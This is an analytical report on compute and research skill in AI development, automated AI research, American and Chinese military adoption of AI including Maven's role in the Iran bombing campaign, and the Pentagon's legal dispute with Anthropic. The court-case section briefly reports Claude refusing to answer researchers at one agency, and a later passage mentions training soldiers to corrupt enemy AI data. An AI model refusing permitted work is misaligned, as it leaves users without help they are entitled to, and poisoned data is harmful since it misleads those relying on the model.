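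F = [γK^r + (1 − γ)L^r]^(1/r), with r = (σ − 1)/σ

where K is compute, L is skilled work and γ is the weight on compute. At σ = 1 the formula becomes K^γ × L^(1−γ), a product much like Trevor Dupuy's formula for combat power.

The table below uses invented figures. The leader has one unit of compute and one of skill, γ is a half, and the rival has a tenth of the leader's compute.

| σ | Rival's output with equal skill | Skill the rival needs to draw level |
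|---|---|---|
| 2 | 43% of the leader's | 2.8 times the leader's |
| 1 | 32% | 10 times |
| 0.5 | 18% | no amount is enough |

In the last row, the rival would reach only 20 per cent of the leader's output even with infinitely many brilliant researchers. With σ = 2, a team like DeepSeek's could plausibly be good enough to match the leader.

Whitfill and Wu (2025), in *Will Compute Bottlenecks Prevent an Intelligence Explosion?*, tried to measure σ. They estimated wages, staff numbers, compute prices and compute use at OpenAI, DeepMind, Anthropic and DeepSeek for various years between 2014 and 2024. Compute became much cheaper relative to researchers in that period, and the companies used far more of it per employee. From this they estimated σ at 2.58, a value at which compute and skill are good substitutes.

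The other calculation assumes that what matters is how many experiments a company can run at close to the size of its best model. Each such experiment needs more compute as models grow, so a company can't necessarily run more of them when chips get cheaper. On that assumption, the estimate of σ was −0.10. The theory doesn't allow negative values, but this estimate is statistically indistinguishable from zero. A value of zero would mean that better researchers achieve nothing extra without more experiments.

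The data are too limited to show which calculation is right, with only 27 observations, each covering one company in one year. Whitfill and Wu also had no direct figures for research compute, so they assumed it was always a third of training compute, based on a press report about OpenAI in 2024. They say that all their checks gave similar results, but when they calculated the price of compute differently, the estimate of 2.58 fell to 0.89. Since that is below 1, compute and skill were complements in both calculations in that check.

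The disagreement is largely about whether the results of small experiments carry over to large models. If they do, a skilled team can test its ideas with little computing power and save the rest for the final training run.

Gundlach, Fogelson and colleagues (2025) found in *On the Origin of Algorithmic Progress in AI* that some of the most important ideas help mainly at large scale. They compared the Transformer, the design behind nearly all modern language models, with an older design called the LSTM. The Transformer needed about 8 times less compute to reach a fairly weak standard of performance and 29 times less to reach a higher one. By extrapolation, it would need 352 times less at the scale of 2023 models. The researchers estimated that the advances they could account for between 2012 and 2023 together cut the compute needed by a factor of 3,360. The Transformer and a better balance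 between model size and training data made up 88 per cent of that reduction, measured on a logarithmic scale.

A developer with little compute therefore gets less out of a published idea, and may reject a good one because it looks unimpressive in a small test. That favours the −0.10 calculation. But the largest model that Gundlach and colleagues trained had 29 million parameters, about one for every 23,000 in V3, so the figure of 352 depends on a very long extrapolation. They also ran no experiments on mixtures of experts, DeepSeek's biggest saving, and instead took a factor of two from other studies.

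DeepSeek isn't a small developer by this standard either, since it trained V3 with more than a hundred times the study's 2023 level of compute. The finding is worse for universities and small countries than for a company with tens of thousands of chips.

### When models do the research

So far, research skill has come from people, and a company with few chips can still hire them. If AI models can do the research, a developer can get more skill by running more copies of them, which takes computing power.

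Under the formula, a rival with a tenth of the leader's compute and equally good people reaches between 18 and 43 per cent of the leader's output. If both relied entirely on equally good AI researchers, the rival could run only a tenth as many. It would then have a tenth of both inputs and reach 10 per cent of the leader's output, whatever the value of σ. DeepSeek would lose the advantage it gained from its engineers.

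Developers' own figures suggest this has begun. In *When AI builds itself* (June 2026), Anthropic said that Claude wrote over 80 per cent of the code the company added to its products and systems in May. In September it said that Claude "leads" 26 per cent of its AI research and development, up from under 1 per cent in February, though Anthropic used its own models to judge this. The same month, OpenAI said in *Research acceleration* that it had an automated research intern, meaning a system that can do well-defined tasks that would take a skilled researcher a few days. People still set its research priorities.

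These figures measure how much work the models do, which may differ a lot from how much they speed up research. On Epoch AI's Capabilities Index, which combines many tests, the best models improved fairly steadily between September 2024 and September 2026, by about 14 points a year. If automation had greatly sped up research by then, that rate would probably have risen.

Better models make AI research more productive, but each further improvement is harder to find. In *The Economics of Recursive Self-Improvement*, Cunningham, Althoff and colleagues (2026) calculate that progress would speed up without extra compute or staff only if each point on the same index raised research productivity by at least 15 per cent. From engineers' reports of how much AI helps them, they put the actual figure at about 9 per cent since coding agents appeared. They call this a rough calculation and think the figure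 has been rising. Engineers can also misjudge how much time a tool saves them.

*Efficiency vs Capability in the Intelligence Explosion* (Tadepalli, 2026) separates the share of research tasks that AI can do from the amount of work it does per unit of compute. Both have to improve fast enough. If AI could do half of all tasks with unlimited speed, research in Tadepalli's model would go only about six times as fast, because people would still have to do the other half. If AI could do nearly every task but used a lot of compute for each, a company could not run enough copies to make much difference.

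Tadepalli ran many simulations with different values for the uncertain quantities, and a self-sustaining acceleration occurred in 49 per cent of them. In 80 per cent of the simulations, the work done per unit of compute was the weaker of the two conditions. He counts the compute needed to run the AI researchers, but not the compute they would need to train models and run experiments. If experiments are as hard to replace as the −0.10 estimate implies, 49 per cent is too high.

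Even without an intelligence explosion, automated research would make a shortage of chips a greater disadvantage, because a developer's chips would have to run the AI researchers, their experiments and the products that pay for both. A rival with fewer chips that obtained an equally good model, by theft or distillation, still couldn't run as many copies of it.

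## How the American and Chinese militaries take up AI

By 2026 both the American and the Chinese armed forces could get good AI models. The Pentagon had approved eight suppliers for its most secret networks, and anyone in China could download DeepSeek's weights. But a model is of little use to an army that has disorganised data, officers who don't trust the model's answers, or too few aircraft to act on them. The best evidence comes from the American bombing of Iran, where AI greatly sped up one part of the work.

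### How Maven works

The Pentagon started Project Maven in 2017 because analysts had far more drone video than they could watch. The American company Palantir later developed it into the Maven Smart System, which covers most of the steps between finding a target and attacking it. Klare (2026) describes the process in *AI Plays Major Role in the War on Iran*, drawing partly on a talk by the Pentagon's chief AI officer.

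1. The system combines radar signals, satellite and drone images, intercepted communications and other data on a single map. Commanders previously had to consult eight or nine separate systems.
2. Computer vision, which is software that recognises objects in images, marks possible targets.
3. Users ask for a list of targets of a certain kind, such as radar stations, ranked by importance. Since late 2024 they have been able to do this through Anthropic's model Claude.
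4. The system proposes which unit should attack, from which direction and with which weapons.
5. An officer approves or rejects the attack.
6. Afterwards, the system reviews the damage reports and produces a new list.

Admiral Brad Cooper, who commands American forces in the Middle East, says humans will always make the final decision to shoot. According to DefenseScoop, he did not name the AI tools his command was using, so Claude's part in the war is known mainly from press reports. Newsmax's *AI at War* (2026) reports that the Pentagon and Palantir declined to comment on how well Maven had performed.

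### Thirteen thousand targets in Iran

The campaign began on 28 February 2026. CENTCOM, which Cooper commands, published two of the official counts below in *Operation Epic Fury Fact Sheet The First 13 Days* (2026) and *Operation Epic Fury Fact Sheet The First 29 Days* (2026). A third comes from Mobility Engineering Technology's *Central Command Claims Strikes on 5,000 Targets in Operation Epic Fury*. The first-day figure comes from O'Connor's *How Trump's Iran war was betrayed by AI* (2026).

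| Period | Targets struck | Average per day since the previous row | Source |
|---|---|---|---|
| First day | over 1,000 | 1,000 | O'Connor |
| 10 days | over 5,000 | 440 | CENTCOM, in Mobility Engineering Technology |
| 13 days | about 6,000 | 330 | CENTCOM |
| 29 days | over 11,000 | 310 | CENTCOM |
| 38 days | over 13,000 | 220 | White House, in Klare |

The daily averages are rough because the totals are rounded, and no independent body has checked the totals. The first-day figure may also include Israeli strikes.

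Steckler cites an official who says that computer vision raised the number of targets the Americans could process from under 100 a day to 1,000, and that adding Claude raised it to 5,000. Yet they struck only about 340 a day on average. Processing a target is not the same as attacking it, since officers reject some and postpone others, but a fifteenfold difference suggests that something else was holding the campaign back. As a simple model,

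strikes per day = the smallest of: targets approved, attacks that forces can deliver, targets left worth hitting

When the first of these was below 100, raising it to 1,000 could make a large difference. Raising it again to 5,000 would do much less, because aircraft and missiles would be the limit. By 28 March, American forces had flown about 11,000 combat flights and struck about as many targets. By July, the last of these mattered too. According to O'Connor, Cooper reportedly told the White House that the target list had been "mostly exhausted".

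Speed matters more against targets that move. LatestLY reports that General Dan Caine, the most senior American officer, said more than 4,000 of the 13,000 targets had emerged in real time. If a missile launcher drives off after twenty minutes, finding it in two leaves time to strike it. A war with China would involve many more such targets, so capacity that wasn't needed against Iran could be valuable there.

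### Faster strikes without strategic success

Steckler, a former army aviation officer, concluded in August 2026 that AI had made the strikes much faster and more numerous but had neither brought strategic success nor changed how America fights. He compares the target count with the number of bombs dropped on Vietnam, which was also a poor measure of success. Later events supported him, since in late November Iran was still attacking American forces in the region and the few oil tankers that tried to use the Strait of Hormuz.

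This verdict is fair to the war but harsh if applied to Maven. Maven helps destroy particular targets, and a president can't learn from targeting software whether destroying them will make Iran give in. Caitlin Talmadge's distinction between fighting well and winning applies here. Nobody can say how the same campaign would have gone without AI. But the war is evidence against the belief that faster targeting would produce victory by itself. Steven Feldstein, a former American official whom O'Connor interviewed, thinks leaders confused the two and were surprised by the result.

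### Mistakes at machine speed

On the first day of the war, an American missile hit a girls' school in the town of Minab. Reported death tolls range from 156 to more than 175, and most of the dead were children. The building had once belonged to a military base, and American intelligence maps had not been updated to show the change, according to a preliminary assessment that Klare describes. Officials told The New York Times that human error was more likely to blame than new technology, while other reports mention overreliance on AI. The Pentagon had not published its findings by late November.

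Militaries killed civilians by relying on old maps long before they used AI. Larry Lewis, a former Pentagon adviser on civilian harm, told O'Connor that such deaths often come from false assumptions that nobody challenges, and that AI can speed up this kind of error if it only copies the existing process.

A similar problem arose earlier, during the 2019 raid on the leader of Islamic State in Syria. Maven detected a vehicle that human observers had missed, and the ground commander called in an attack on it. A survivor said that he and his two friends, who were killed, were farm workers on their way home. The US military rejected his account. *Maven's dawn* (Shabibi, 2026), which describes this case, also examines American strikes in Somalia and finds no evidence that introducing AI reduced harm to civilians there. AI's effect on civilian harm is hard to assess further because the military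 keeps secret which strikes used Maven.

The public evidence on Maven's accuracy dates from 2024. Evaluations that year by the US Army's 18th Airborne Corps found that Maven identified objects correctly 60 per cent of the time, compared with 84 per cent for human analysts, according to War on the Rocks. These figures predate the Iran campaign, so the gap may have closed or even reversed since. They also cover only object recognition, the second of the six steps.

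Still, the 2024 accuracy rates, 60% for the system and 84% for analysts, show why speed and accuracy have to be considered together. If the system examined 1,000 objects in the time analysts take to examine 100, it would get 600 right and 400 wrong, while the analysts would get 84 right and 16 wrong. The system would identify about seven times as many objects correctly but make 25 times as many mistakes, so its usefulness depends heavily on whether anyone has time to check its results.

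Intelligence officials want Maven to support 1,000 good targeting decisions an hour. In 2024 Emelia Probasco of the Center for Security and Emerging Technology (CSET), a research centre at Georgetown University, reported that about 20 people in the 18th Airborne Corps could do work that had taken more than 2,000 in the 2003 invasion of Iraq. If 20 people shared 1,000 decisions an hour, each would have 72 seconds per decision. That may be enough time to approve an attack on a tank in open desert, but it is too short to find out that a base has become a school.

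### Steckler's eight bottlenecks

Targeting may be one of the easier military jobs to automate, because it consists largely of handling information at a headquarters. Steckler looks at a harder case, drones that can carry out missions without a pilot, and identifies eight obstacles that slow their spread through the American forces. The table lists all eight, but the grouping is not Steckler's.

| Group | Bottleneck | What he expects a major war to do |
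|---|---|---|
| Technical | Unsolved engineering problems | Bring money and talent, but perhaps not solve the hardest ones |
| Technical | Testing | Speed it up, down to a minimum standard of safety |
| Industrial | Too little manufacturing | Raise output, but not supply missing components |
| Organisational | Politics | Remove most obstacles within weeks |
| Organisational | Bureaucracy | Remove much of it soon afterwards |
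| Organisational | Culture | Overcome resistance after early failures |
| Organisational | Fitting new systems into units | Leave most of the difficulty in place |
| Organisational | Human approval of missions | Speed up some steps, but keep people in charge |

Most of the technical problems come from size. A small drone can't carry a large computer, and the best object-recognition models perform about 30 per cent worse on hardware small enough to fit. Good data are also scarce. In 2024 the manager of an army AI programme said its data were scattered and unlabelled, which makes them hard to train models on.

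American factories would struggle to make as many drones as Ukraine does. One manufacturer told CNN that building them in the United States costs a hundred times as much, because American rules restrict Chinese parts. The Pentagon's Replicator programme, launched in 2023, was supposed to deliver thousands of autonomous systems within two years but delivered only hundreds in that time. A more encouraging case is LUCAS, an attack drone that a very small company copied from an Iranian design. It was flying in combat less than a year after the company won a $30 million contract.

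Steckler knows the organisational problems at first hand. In Iraq in 2006, an army task force combined drones with Apache attack helicopters, and its commander says this raised the success rate of missions from 80 per cent to as much as 95 per cent. The task force gave each aircraft whatever job suited it and kept changing its equipment. From 2014 the army tried again by attaching an older drone, the Shadow, to Apache squadrons to help the pilots see more. The Shadow took too long to launch and couldn't fly in weather that the helicopters could handle. Some units left it at home when they went to war, yet the army kept the scheme going until 2025. In 2021 the army named Steckler's squadron its best aviation battalion, partly for sticking with the scheme.

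The comparison is imperfect because the drones and the enemies differed. But the army had access to drones and helicopters throughout, and it did worse with them in the second attempt, largely because it assumed that drones should serve pilots.

Whether a unit uses the technology it has can also depend on trust. In 2024, during the fighting with Yemen's Houthis, the captain of an American warship put off installing an AI-based software update because he wasn't sure about using it in combat. His caution was probably sensible, since nobody had given him the training or doctrine to judge the update.

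Sweeney (2025), in *Honchoing AI in the Air Force*, suggests putting AI engineers inside ordinary squadrons, where they could see which tasks to automate. In one example, four fighters are guarding an important aircraft when their refuelling plane moves. At least two must stay on guard, so the pilots have to work out when each pair should leave to refuel. A computer could easily do this arithmetic, which is hard to do while flying a fighter, but a developer far away might never hear of the problem. The proposal applies Jeffrey Ding's argument about electricity and ordinary engineers to one air force, though Sweeney supports it with an imagined engineer rather than a trial.

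Without such people, projects tend to stay small. In a survey of Pentagon technology managers, 88 per cent said their organisation was more likely to start a new AI pilot than to expand an existing one, according to MeriTalk's *The Pentagon's Push From Lab to Operational AI*. This is only weak support because it comes from a trade publication.

Steckler expects war to remove the political and bureaucratic obstacles first, and he thinks the missing components and the work of retraining units would take longer to overcome. His evidence is mostly interviews and individual cases, so his forecasts are informed judgements, but the history he cites supports his point about retraining. Ukraine's best pilots began learning to fly F-16s in 2023, in the middle of a war for survival, and the aircraft still took well over a year to have much effect.

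### The 30-day rule and the missing testers

In January 2026 the Pentagon published a strategy to become an "AI-first" force. The strategy set up a Barrier Removal Board, which can waive internal rules on testing, contracts and hiring, and required the Pentagon to adopt the leading commercial models within 30 days of their release. A presidential memorandum in June repeated the deadline and, after a dispute between the Pentagon and Anthropic, required the Pentagon to end contracts with companies that limit how it may use their models.

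The strategy set a July deadline for the first demonstrations of its most important projects, but the Pentagon missed it and has said nothing about the projects' progress, War on the Rocks reports. The 30-day rule also conflicts with the security certification required for government networks, which can take 12 to 18 months. Developers release new models every few months, so a model could be replaced more than once before a unit gets permission to use it.

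Meanwhile, the Pentagon has fewer people to test what it adopts. In May 2025 Defense Secretary Pete Hegseth ordered large cuts to the office that independently tests weapons. Steckler says the cuts removed nearly 74 per cent of its staff and 80 per cent of its budget, while War on the Rocks says it lost roughly half its staff. The two sources may be counting contractors differently. The office has since dropped nearly 100 programmes from its oversight list.

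The Government Accountability Office (GAO), which audits the government for Congress, reported on 14 October 2026 that the Pentagon division responsible for safe and reliable AI had filled only three of its ten posts by February. In April, 29 of the 64 tasks in the Pentagon's plan for responsible AI were unfinished. A council meant to share lessons between the services did not meet from late 2024 until August 2025, according to Military Times' *Pentagon AI oversight office struggles to keep pace with department's ambitions* (2026).

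GAO also surveyed officials from ten of the Pentagon's 300 or more AI projects, according to KJZZ's *The Pentagon's guidelines for "responsible AI" aren't always followed, report shows* (2026). Six said their teams had identified risks in using the system in operations, four said the system's requirements did not match the department's principles, and three didn't know whether anyone would monitor it once it was in use. Ten projects are too few to represent the rest, and some were at an early stage. A careful team should identify risks, so the three officials who didn't know about monitoring are more worrying than the six whose teams had found risks. The Pentagon accepted GAO's recommendations to fill the posts and give the council a charter, but had done neither by 22 October.

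### Moving fast or testing first

Hegseth argues that military AI is a race, and that moving too slowly endangers the United States more than using imperfect systems. Some history supports him. Hundreds of Americans died in Iraq because vehicles that could withstand roadside bombs arrived years late. Ukraine used to take one or two years to approve an uncrewed system and can now do it in two weeks. A Ukrainian soldier told Steckler that if something goes wrong, "we simply stop using it". Long tests can also be wasted if a model changes before they finish, and some faults only show up in use.

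Haste has hurt the Americans too. In Vietnam they rushed the M-16 rifle into service, and it often jammed. In the Second World War, the B-29 bomber went into production before testing was complete, and they lost more of them to engine trouble than to enemy fire. Switchblade drones did badly in Ukraine because nobody had tested them properly against heavy electronic jamming. Testing can also speed up adoption, since officers are more willing to use a system they have reason to trust.

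The soldier's rule works for a cheap drone with a pilot, where a failure is obvious and costs a few hundred dollars. It works much less well for software that recommends targets, because a wrong recommendation can look like a right one until after the strike. A 30-day deadline is therefore reasonable for software that drafts reports or plans fuel, but too short for software that recommends targets, unless testers can check it in that time. They might do much of this by running each new model on recorded cases where the right answer is known. But that would take more testers, and Hegseth has cut their number while shortening the deadline.

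### What Chinese contracts show

No outsider has seen China's armed forces use AI in a war, and no Chinese auditor publishes reports like GAO's. Most of the evidence comes from contract notices, patents and military journals. Steckler believes China has invested in the very means of spreading technology that the United States struggles with, but he studied American forces and didn't test this.

In the most systematic study of the contracts, Ryan Fedasiuk and two colleagues at CSET found 343 AI contracts among some 66,000 Chinese military purchasing records from 2020. They estimated that China's armed forces were spending more than $1.6 billion a year on AI, for purposes such as analysing intelligence, predicting equipment failures and guiding drones. American forces were buying AI for much the same purposes.

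A later CSET study by Cole McFaul, Sam Bresnick and Daniel Chou covered 2,857 AI-related contract awards from 2023 and 2024. The awards went to 1,560 organisations, only 338 of which won more than one. State arms companies and their research institutes were still among the biggest winners, but nearly three quarters of the 338 were firms from outside the traditional arms industry, many of them founded since 2010. The Chinese military can evidently buy from young technology companies, as the Pentagon has long tried to do.

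So many single contracts could mean China has a large and competitive market. They could also mean each unit is buying its own small project and few of these spread to other units, which is what American managers complain of at home. The notices don't settle this, because they record what a unit ordered, not whether anyone used it. They also leave out most secret work, which probably includes the most important systems.

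China's military has no trouble getting AI models. Reuters reported in 2024 that researchers linked to the military had adapted an early version of Meta's open-weight Llama, and in 2025 that about a dozen military tenders that year had mentioned DeepSeek. Reuters also reported a claim by researchers at a university in Xi'an that a system using DeepSeek had assessed 10,000 battlefield situations in 48 seconds, a job that they said would take human planners 48 hours. That figure measures only speed, not the quality of the assessments. American officials make similar claims about Maven, which, unlike the Xi'an system, has been used in a war.

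### Command, purges and inexperience

Chinese units usually have a commander and a political commissar of equal rank, and a Communist Party committee makes the major decisions. An officer who waits for a committee to decide will gain little from a computer that finds a target in seconds. Chinese military newspapers have also complained for years of "five incapables", meaning that some officers can't judge a situation, understand their superiors' intentions, make decisions, deploy troops or deal with surprises. These complaints may be exaggerated, since they are meant to make officers train harder.

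Centralised command could also help China, because a leadership that can order every service to use the same data standards would avoid some of the quarrels that slow the Pentagon. China has shown that it can reorganise on a large scale. It created a Strategic Support Force for space, cyber and electronic warfare at the end of 2015, then abolished it in 2024 and divided its work among new forces. The second reorganisation might show flexibility, or it might mean that the first one failed.

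Elsa Kania, an American analyst of the Chinese military, has suggested that leaders who distrust their junior officers may be more willing to hand decisions to machines. If so, AI would partly make up for weak organisation, though more easily in planning at headquarters than at the front, where soldiers still have to do physical work themselves. In 1991, for example, Iraqi crews piled sand around their tanks instead of digging them into the ground.

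President Xi Jinping's purges have removed many of the people who would manage these changes. Li Shangfu, who had run the department that buys weapons, lost his post as defence minister in 2023. In October 2025 the party expelled He Weidong, one of the two vice-chairmen of the commission that controls the armed forces, along with eight other senior officers. In January 2026 the government announced that it was investigating the other vice-chairman, Zhang Youxia.

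The purges seem to have disrupted arms purchases. The Stockholm International Peace Research Institute found that the arms revenues of China's largest weapons companies fell by about 10 per cent in 2024, and blamed corruption cases that had delayed or cancelled contracts. In the long run, the purges could improve purchasing if they remove officers who took bribes for bad equipment. They could also teach the remaining officers to avoid experiments and hide failures, which is roughly how the Shadow programme lasted so long in an army without purges. Outsiders can't yet tell which effect is stronger.

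China last fought a major war in 1979, against Vietnam. Zhang was one of the few senior officers who had seen combat there, and anyone who was 20 at the time is now 67. Inexperience matters for AI because models need examples to learn from. The Americans trained Maven on thousands of hours of drone video from real conflicts. In a 2024 review of Chinese military journals, Bresnick found experts worrying about a shortage of good data, as well as about poor networks and whether commanders could trust AI.

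China can fill part of the gap with exercises, simulations and study of the wars in Ukraine and Iran. According to Steckler, it is reportedly also training soldiers to deceive enemy AI by corrupting its data. But if China has a system like Maven, nobody has been able to compare its recommendations with the results of a real bombing campaign. The Americans can now do that with 13,000 targets, if they assign enough people.

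## AI firms that decide who may use their models

Anyone can download DeepSeek's weights, but the companies that own the strongest American models decide who may use them and for what. Even the American military therefore needs a supplier's consent. In 2026 the Pentagon, which the Trump administration calls the Department of War, tried to make Anthropic, one of these companies, give up that control.

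### The two uses Anthropic refused

*Order on Cross Motions for Summary Judgment* (2026), a ruling by Judge Rita Lin of the U.S. District Court for the Northern District of California, includes emails and statements from both sides. American defence and intelligence agencies had used Anthropic's model Claude since 2024. The Pentagon vetted the company for 18 months before giving it a top-secret clearance, and in July 2025 awarded it a two-year agreement worth up to $200 million. By January 2026, Claude's military terms of use allowed even offensive cyber operations, but they had always prohibited mass surveillance of Americans and lethal autonomous warfare, in which weapons attack without human involvement.

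In autumn 2025 the Pentagon told Anthropic to drop every restriction and accept a contract "for all lawful uses". Anthropic dropped most of them but kept those on lethal autonomous warfare and mass surveillance of Americans. Its chief executive, Dario Amodei, told officials that Claude was not yet reliable enough for lethal autonomous warfare, where a mistake could be very serious. On surveillance, he was concerned that AI makes possible things that existing law was not written to address, so a promise to obey the law would not rule them out. For example, officials can legally buy some data about people's movements, and AI could combine it into profiles of millions of Americans.

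The Pentagon's spokesman, Sean Parnell, said in February that it had no interest in either of the uses Anthropic restricted, according to Fox News' *US military confirms use of ‘advanced AI tools’ in Iran conflict*. So the two sides were arguing mainly about who should decide. Defense Secretary Pete Hegseth said that no supplier would hold a veto over the military. Emil Michael, the under secretary who negotiated with Anthropic, also had a practical worry, since a commander under attack can't depend on reaching a supplier by phone. He said the company's leaders had told him in December that officials would have to call Anthropic in real time for an exception to one of the two limits.

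In a public statement on 26 February, Amodei accepted that the Pentagon, not private companies, makes military decisions. He said Anthropic had never objected to a particular operation, but that it "cannot in good conscience" give the Pentagon the access it wanted.

### From the ultimatum to the courts

Hegseth had met Amodei two days earlier. He praised Claude's "exquisite capabilities" but said he had many other suppliers, and gave Anthropic until 5 p.m. on 27 February to agree. Otherwise he would label it a supply-chain risk, or use the Defense Production Act to force it to provide Claude without the limits.

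Anthropic did not give in. On 27 February President Trump ordered every federal agency to stop using its technology, and Hegseth forbade military contractors to do any business with the company. Both allowed up to six months for the switch. The next day the United States began bombing Iran, using Claude to rank targets. On 4 March, a day after Hegseth signed the formal designation, Michael emailed Amodei that they were "very close" to a deal.

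They did not reach one. On 9 March Anthropic sued in two courts because Hegseth had relied on two different laws. The table shows what happened to each measure the government used or threatened.

| Measure | What it does | Position in late November 2026 |
|---|---|---|
| Choosing another supplier | Ends Anthropic's own military work | Nobody disputes the Pentagon's right to do this |
| Designation under Section 3252 | Excludes a supplier if an "adversary" might sabotage national security systems through it | Judge Lin ruled it unlawful on 27 August |
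| Designation under FASCSA, a supply-chain law of 2018 | Excludes a supplier if "any person" might do something similar | A Washington appeals court upheld it by 2–1 on 25 September |
| Boycott by contractors | Stops contractors dealing with Anthropic even on civilian work | Judge Lin ruled it unlawful |
| Presidential order | Stops all federal agencies using Claude | Judge Lin ruled it unlawful retaliation |
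| Defense Production Act | Compels a company to supply the government | Hegseth threatened it but did not use it |

Judge Lin found that the government had punished Anthropic for criticising it in public. By then the government had largely abandoned its claim that the company could interfere with Claude during an operation. Anthropic could not see, change or shut down a copy already running on military systems.

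The appeals court thought that did not settle the matter under FASCSA. According to Mondaq's *D.C. Circuit Upholds Exclusion Of Anthropic From DOW Supply Chain Under FASCSA*, it held that the way Anthropic trains Claude could constrain military operations even if the company did nothing further to the model. Steptoe's *D.C. Circuit Clarifies Scope Of Department Of War’s Exclusion Authority Under FASCSA* (2026) describes the evidence as Claude's refusal to answer researchers at one agency and the government's statement that Anthropic had claimed a possible operation would break its terms. The dissenting judge thought FASCSA, like the other law, required malicious intent.

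Judge Lin had read the same two incidents differently. In one, the Centers for Disease Control and Prevention had been using the ordinary commercial version of Claude, and Anthropic worked with the government to fix the problem. In the other, an Anthropic executive had questioned a use of Claude in a remark to a software supplier, but Amodei told the Pentagon before the ban that the company had no objection.

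The incidents are weak evidence that Claude would fail in battle, but the appeals court's general point is sound. SpaceX can cut off a Starlink terminal at any time, whereas Anthropic's influence over a delivered model comes from how it trained the model. A buyer can test the model for unwanted refusals but can't be sure of finding them all. That is true of every developer's models, so it is a better reason to test models than to exclude one company.

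On 13 October, Anthropic asked the full appeals court to rehear the case, arguing that the ruling puts American companies at risk of punishment for refusing Pentagon demands (Law360, *Anthropic Urges DC Circ. To Revisit Defense Supply Risk Ban*). The government replied on 18 November that the case raises no legal question of broad significance (Foretek, 2026, *Feds Urge DC Circ. To Deny Anthropic Risk Suit Rehearing Bid*). In *The D.C. Circuit Curbed Pro-executive Panels Before. Is Anthropic’s Case Next?*, Morse (2026) expects a rehearing because the court has overturned rulings in the executive's favour in three major cases since 2018.

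### Who needed whom

Hegseth was right that he had other suppliers. OpenAI announced a deal with the Pentagon within hours of the break. On 1 May the Pentagon went from one approved supplier of advanced AI on its most secret networks to eight. The eight suppliers' models may not have been equally good, but Google and OpenAI both had models near the top of general tests that spring. AI companies had also wanted military work for some time. Bowne surveyed and interviewed their managers for *Attracting Commercial Artificial Intelligence Firms to Support National Security through Collaborative Contracts* (2023) and found that they considered the Pentagon an attractive customer despite its contracting rules.

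In a memorandum on 5 June, Trump made the Pentagon's refusal to accept suppliers' limits a general policy and repeated the 30-day deadline for adopting new models. War on the Rocks points out that this favours suppliers that impose the fewest limits at a time when the Pentagon is short of testers. The policy also makes it risky for one company to insist on limits alone, since its rivals can take the work. If OpenAI, Google and Anthropic had all insisted on the same two limits, the Pentagon would have had far less choice.

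Switching was harder than Hegseth's remark suggested. The Pentagon gave itself about six months to remove Claude, and used it in a major war in the meantime. Contractors had to find out where they had used Claude and rebuild some of their products, and trade associations told the court that this had disrupted contracts and partnerships. But the difficulty of switching gave Anthropic little bargaining power, because the Pentagon could keep using the copies it had while it looked for replacements.

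The government's power over Anthropic came mainly from the boycott and the government-wide ban, both of which Judge Lin had blocked since March, rather than from being a customer. The July 2025 agreement was worth at most about $100 million a year, which a large AI company could afford to lose. Anthropic told the court that the full set of measures could cost it "multiple billions of dollars" of revenue in 2026, at least twenty times as much. More than a hundred business customers had contacted the company about them.

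Court protection meant Anthropic could afford to refuse. When its shares began trading on 19 November, a CNBC interviewer put the company's value at almost $2 trillion, according to Freedom Bunker's *"Definitely" A Supply Chain Risk* (2026). Michael told CNBC the next day that Anthropic was still a supply-chain risk because its terms ruled out battlefield management and weapons development. That doesn't match the court record, in which only two restrictions remained in dispute. He may have meant the company's ordinary commercial terms, which are stricter.

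### Mythos and GPT-6 Astra

The Pentagon's position was weaker when it wanted something only Anthropic had. On 7 April 2026 the company announced Mythos, a model unusually good at finding security flaws in software. Attackers can use such flaws to break in, so Anthropic did not release the model to the public. Through a programme called Project Glasswing, it chose a group of organisations, including Amazon, Apple, Google, Microsoft and JPMorgan Chase, to use Mythos for defence by finding flaws and repairing them. Anthropic briefed senior American officials before anyone outside the company could use the model, and later gave government partners access.

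Ten days after the announcement, Amodei was discussing Mythos with senior White House officials. According to news reports that Judge Lin cites, the National Security Agency, part of the Pentagon, had begun to deploy it. In May, Michael called Mythos "a separate national security moment" on CNBC. That spring, the government had banned Claude, for which it had substitutes, but sought access to Mythos, for which it apparently had no equally good substitute. The comparison isn't perfect, because Judge Lin's injunction of 26 March had also made it easier for agencies to work with Anthropic.

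OpenAI took a similar approach in September with GPT-6 Astra, the first model it rated "Critical" for cyber risk on its own scale. The public version refuses advanced cyber requests. Axios reported that OpenAI limited the full cyber functions to a small group of testers and planned to widen access through a programme called Daybreak. For both models, the developer chose the users, and outside organisations such as hospitals or foreign ministries had no right to be included.

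OpenAI's announcement came less than five months after Anthropic's. OpenAI probably needed no longer than that to catch up, since it sets its own thresholds and had already treated an earlier model as a high cyber risk in February. Chinese developers may need longer. CAISI, the American testing centre, estimated that DeepSeek's V4-Pro was eight months behind in general. If Chinese developers' cyber skills lag by the same amount, they would match the April version of Mythos around the end of 2026. Once the weights of such a model are public, nobody can control who uses it. Selective release therefore gives defenders months to repair their software, but the advantage is temporary.

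### What allies can get

Allied governments benefited from some of those repairs without access to the models. When Microsoft or Apple fixes a flaw, customers everywhere receive the update. But nobody outside a country is likely to check the software that runs its tax office or its warships. To check that software itself with Mythos or Astra, an ally needs the developer's permission, and possibly the goodwill of the American government.

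Britain got better access than most countries. Its AI Security Institute tested Mythos in the spring, and it later tested Astra before release with OpenAI's cyber filters switched off, as The Next Web reported in September. Britain's only leading developer was London-based DeepMind, which belongs to Google, an American company. Britain gained access through organisation instead, by spending several years building a team whose test results developers found useful. But testing is limited access, because an institute that may examine a model can't necessarily give it to the people who defend the country's power grid.

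Few of the tools Washington used against Anthropic would work for an allied government. An ally's military contracts are smaller, and its laws can't compel a company in California to supply it. It could threaten to shut the company out of its market, but that would also deprive its own firms of the models. Its best protection is to have several suppliers that aren't all subject to the same government. Open-weight models also help, though they are usually months behind the best models.

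### Early access for the Pentagon

In the article that blames distillation for China's progress, Elbaum proposes that the Pentagon get important new models before the public does. The Pentagon would place staff inside the leading AI companies to watch for major advances, then negotiate a period of exclusive use when they found one. Rivals can't copy a model's answers until it is available, so the armed forces would gain time to adapt the model. A presidential order already provides for federal access to some models up to 30 days before release.

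Whether this would help depends on how quickly the Pentagon can use what it gets:

military lead = time a rival needs to copy the model after release + Pentagon's head start − time the Pentagon needs to put it to use

The figures below are invented.

| Rival copies it in | Head start | Pentagon uses it after | Who has it in use first |
|---|---|---|---|
| 6 months | none | 12 months | the rival, by 6 months |
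| 6 months | 1 month | 12 months | the rival, by 5 months |
| 6 months | 1 month | 2 months | the Pentagon, by 5 months |

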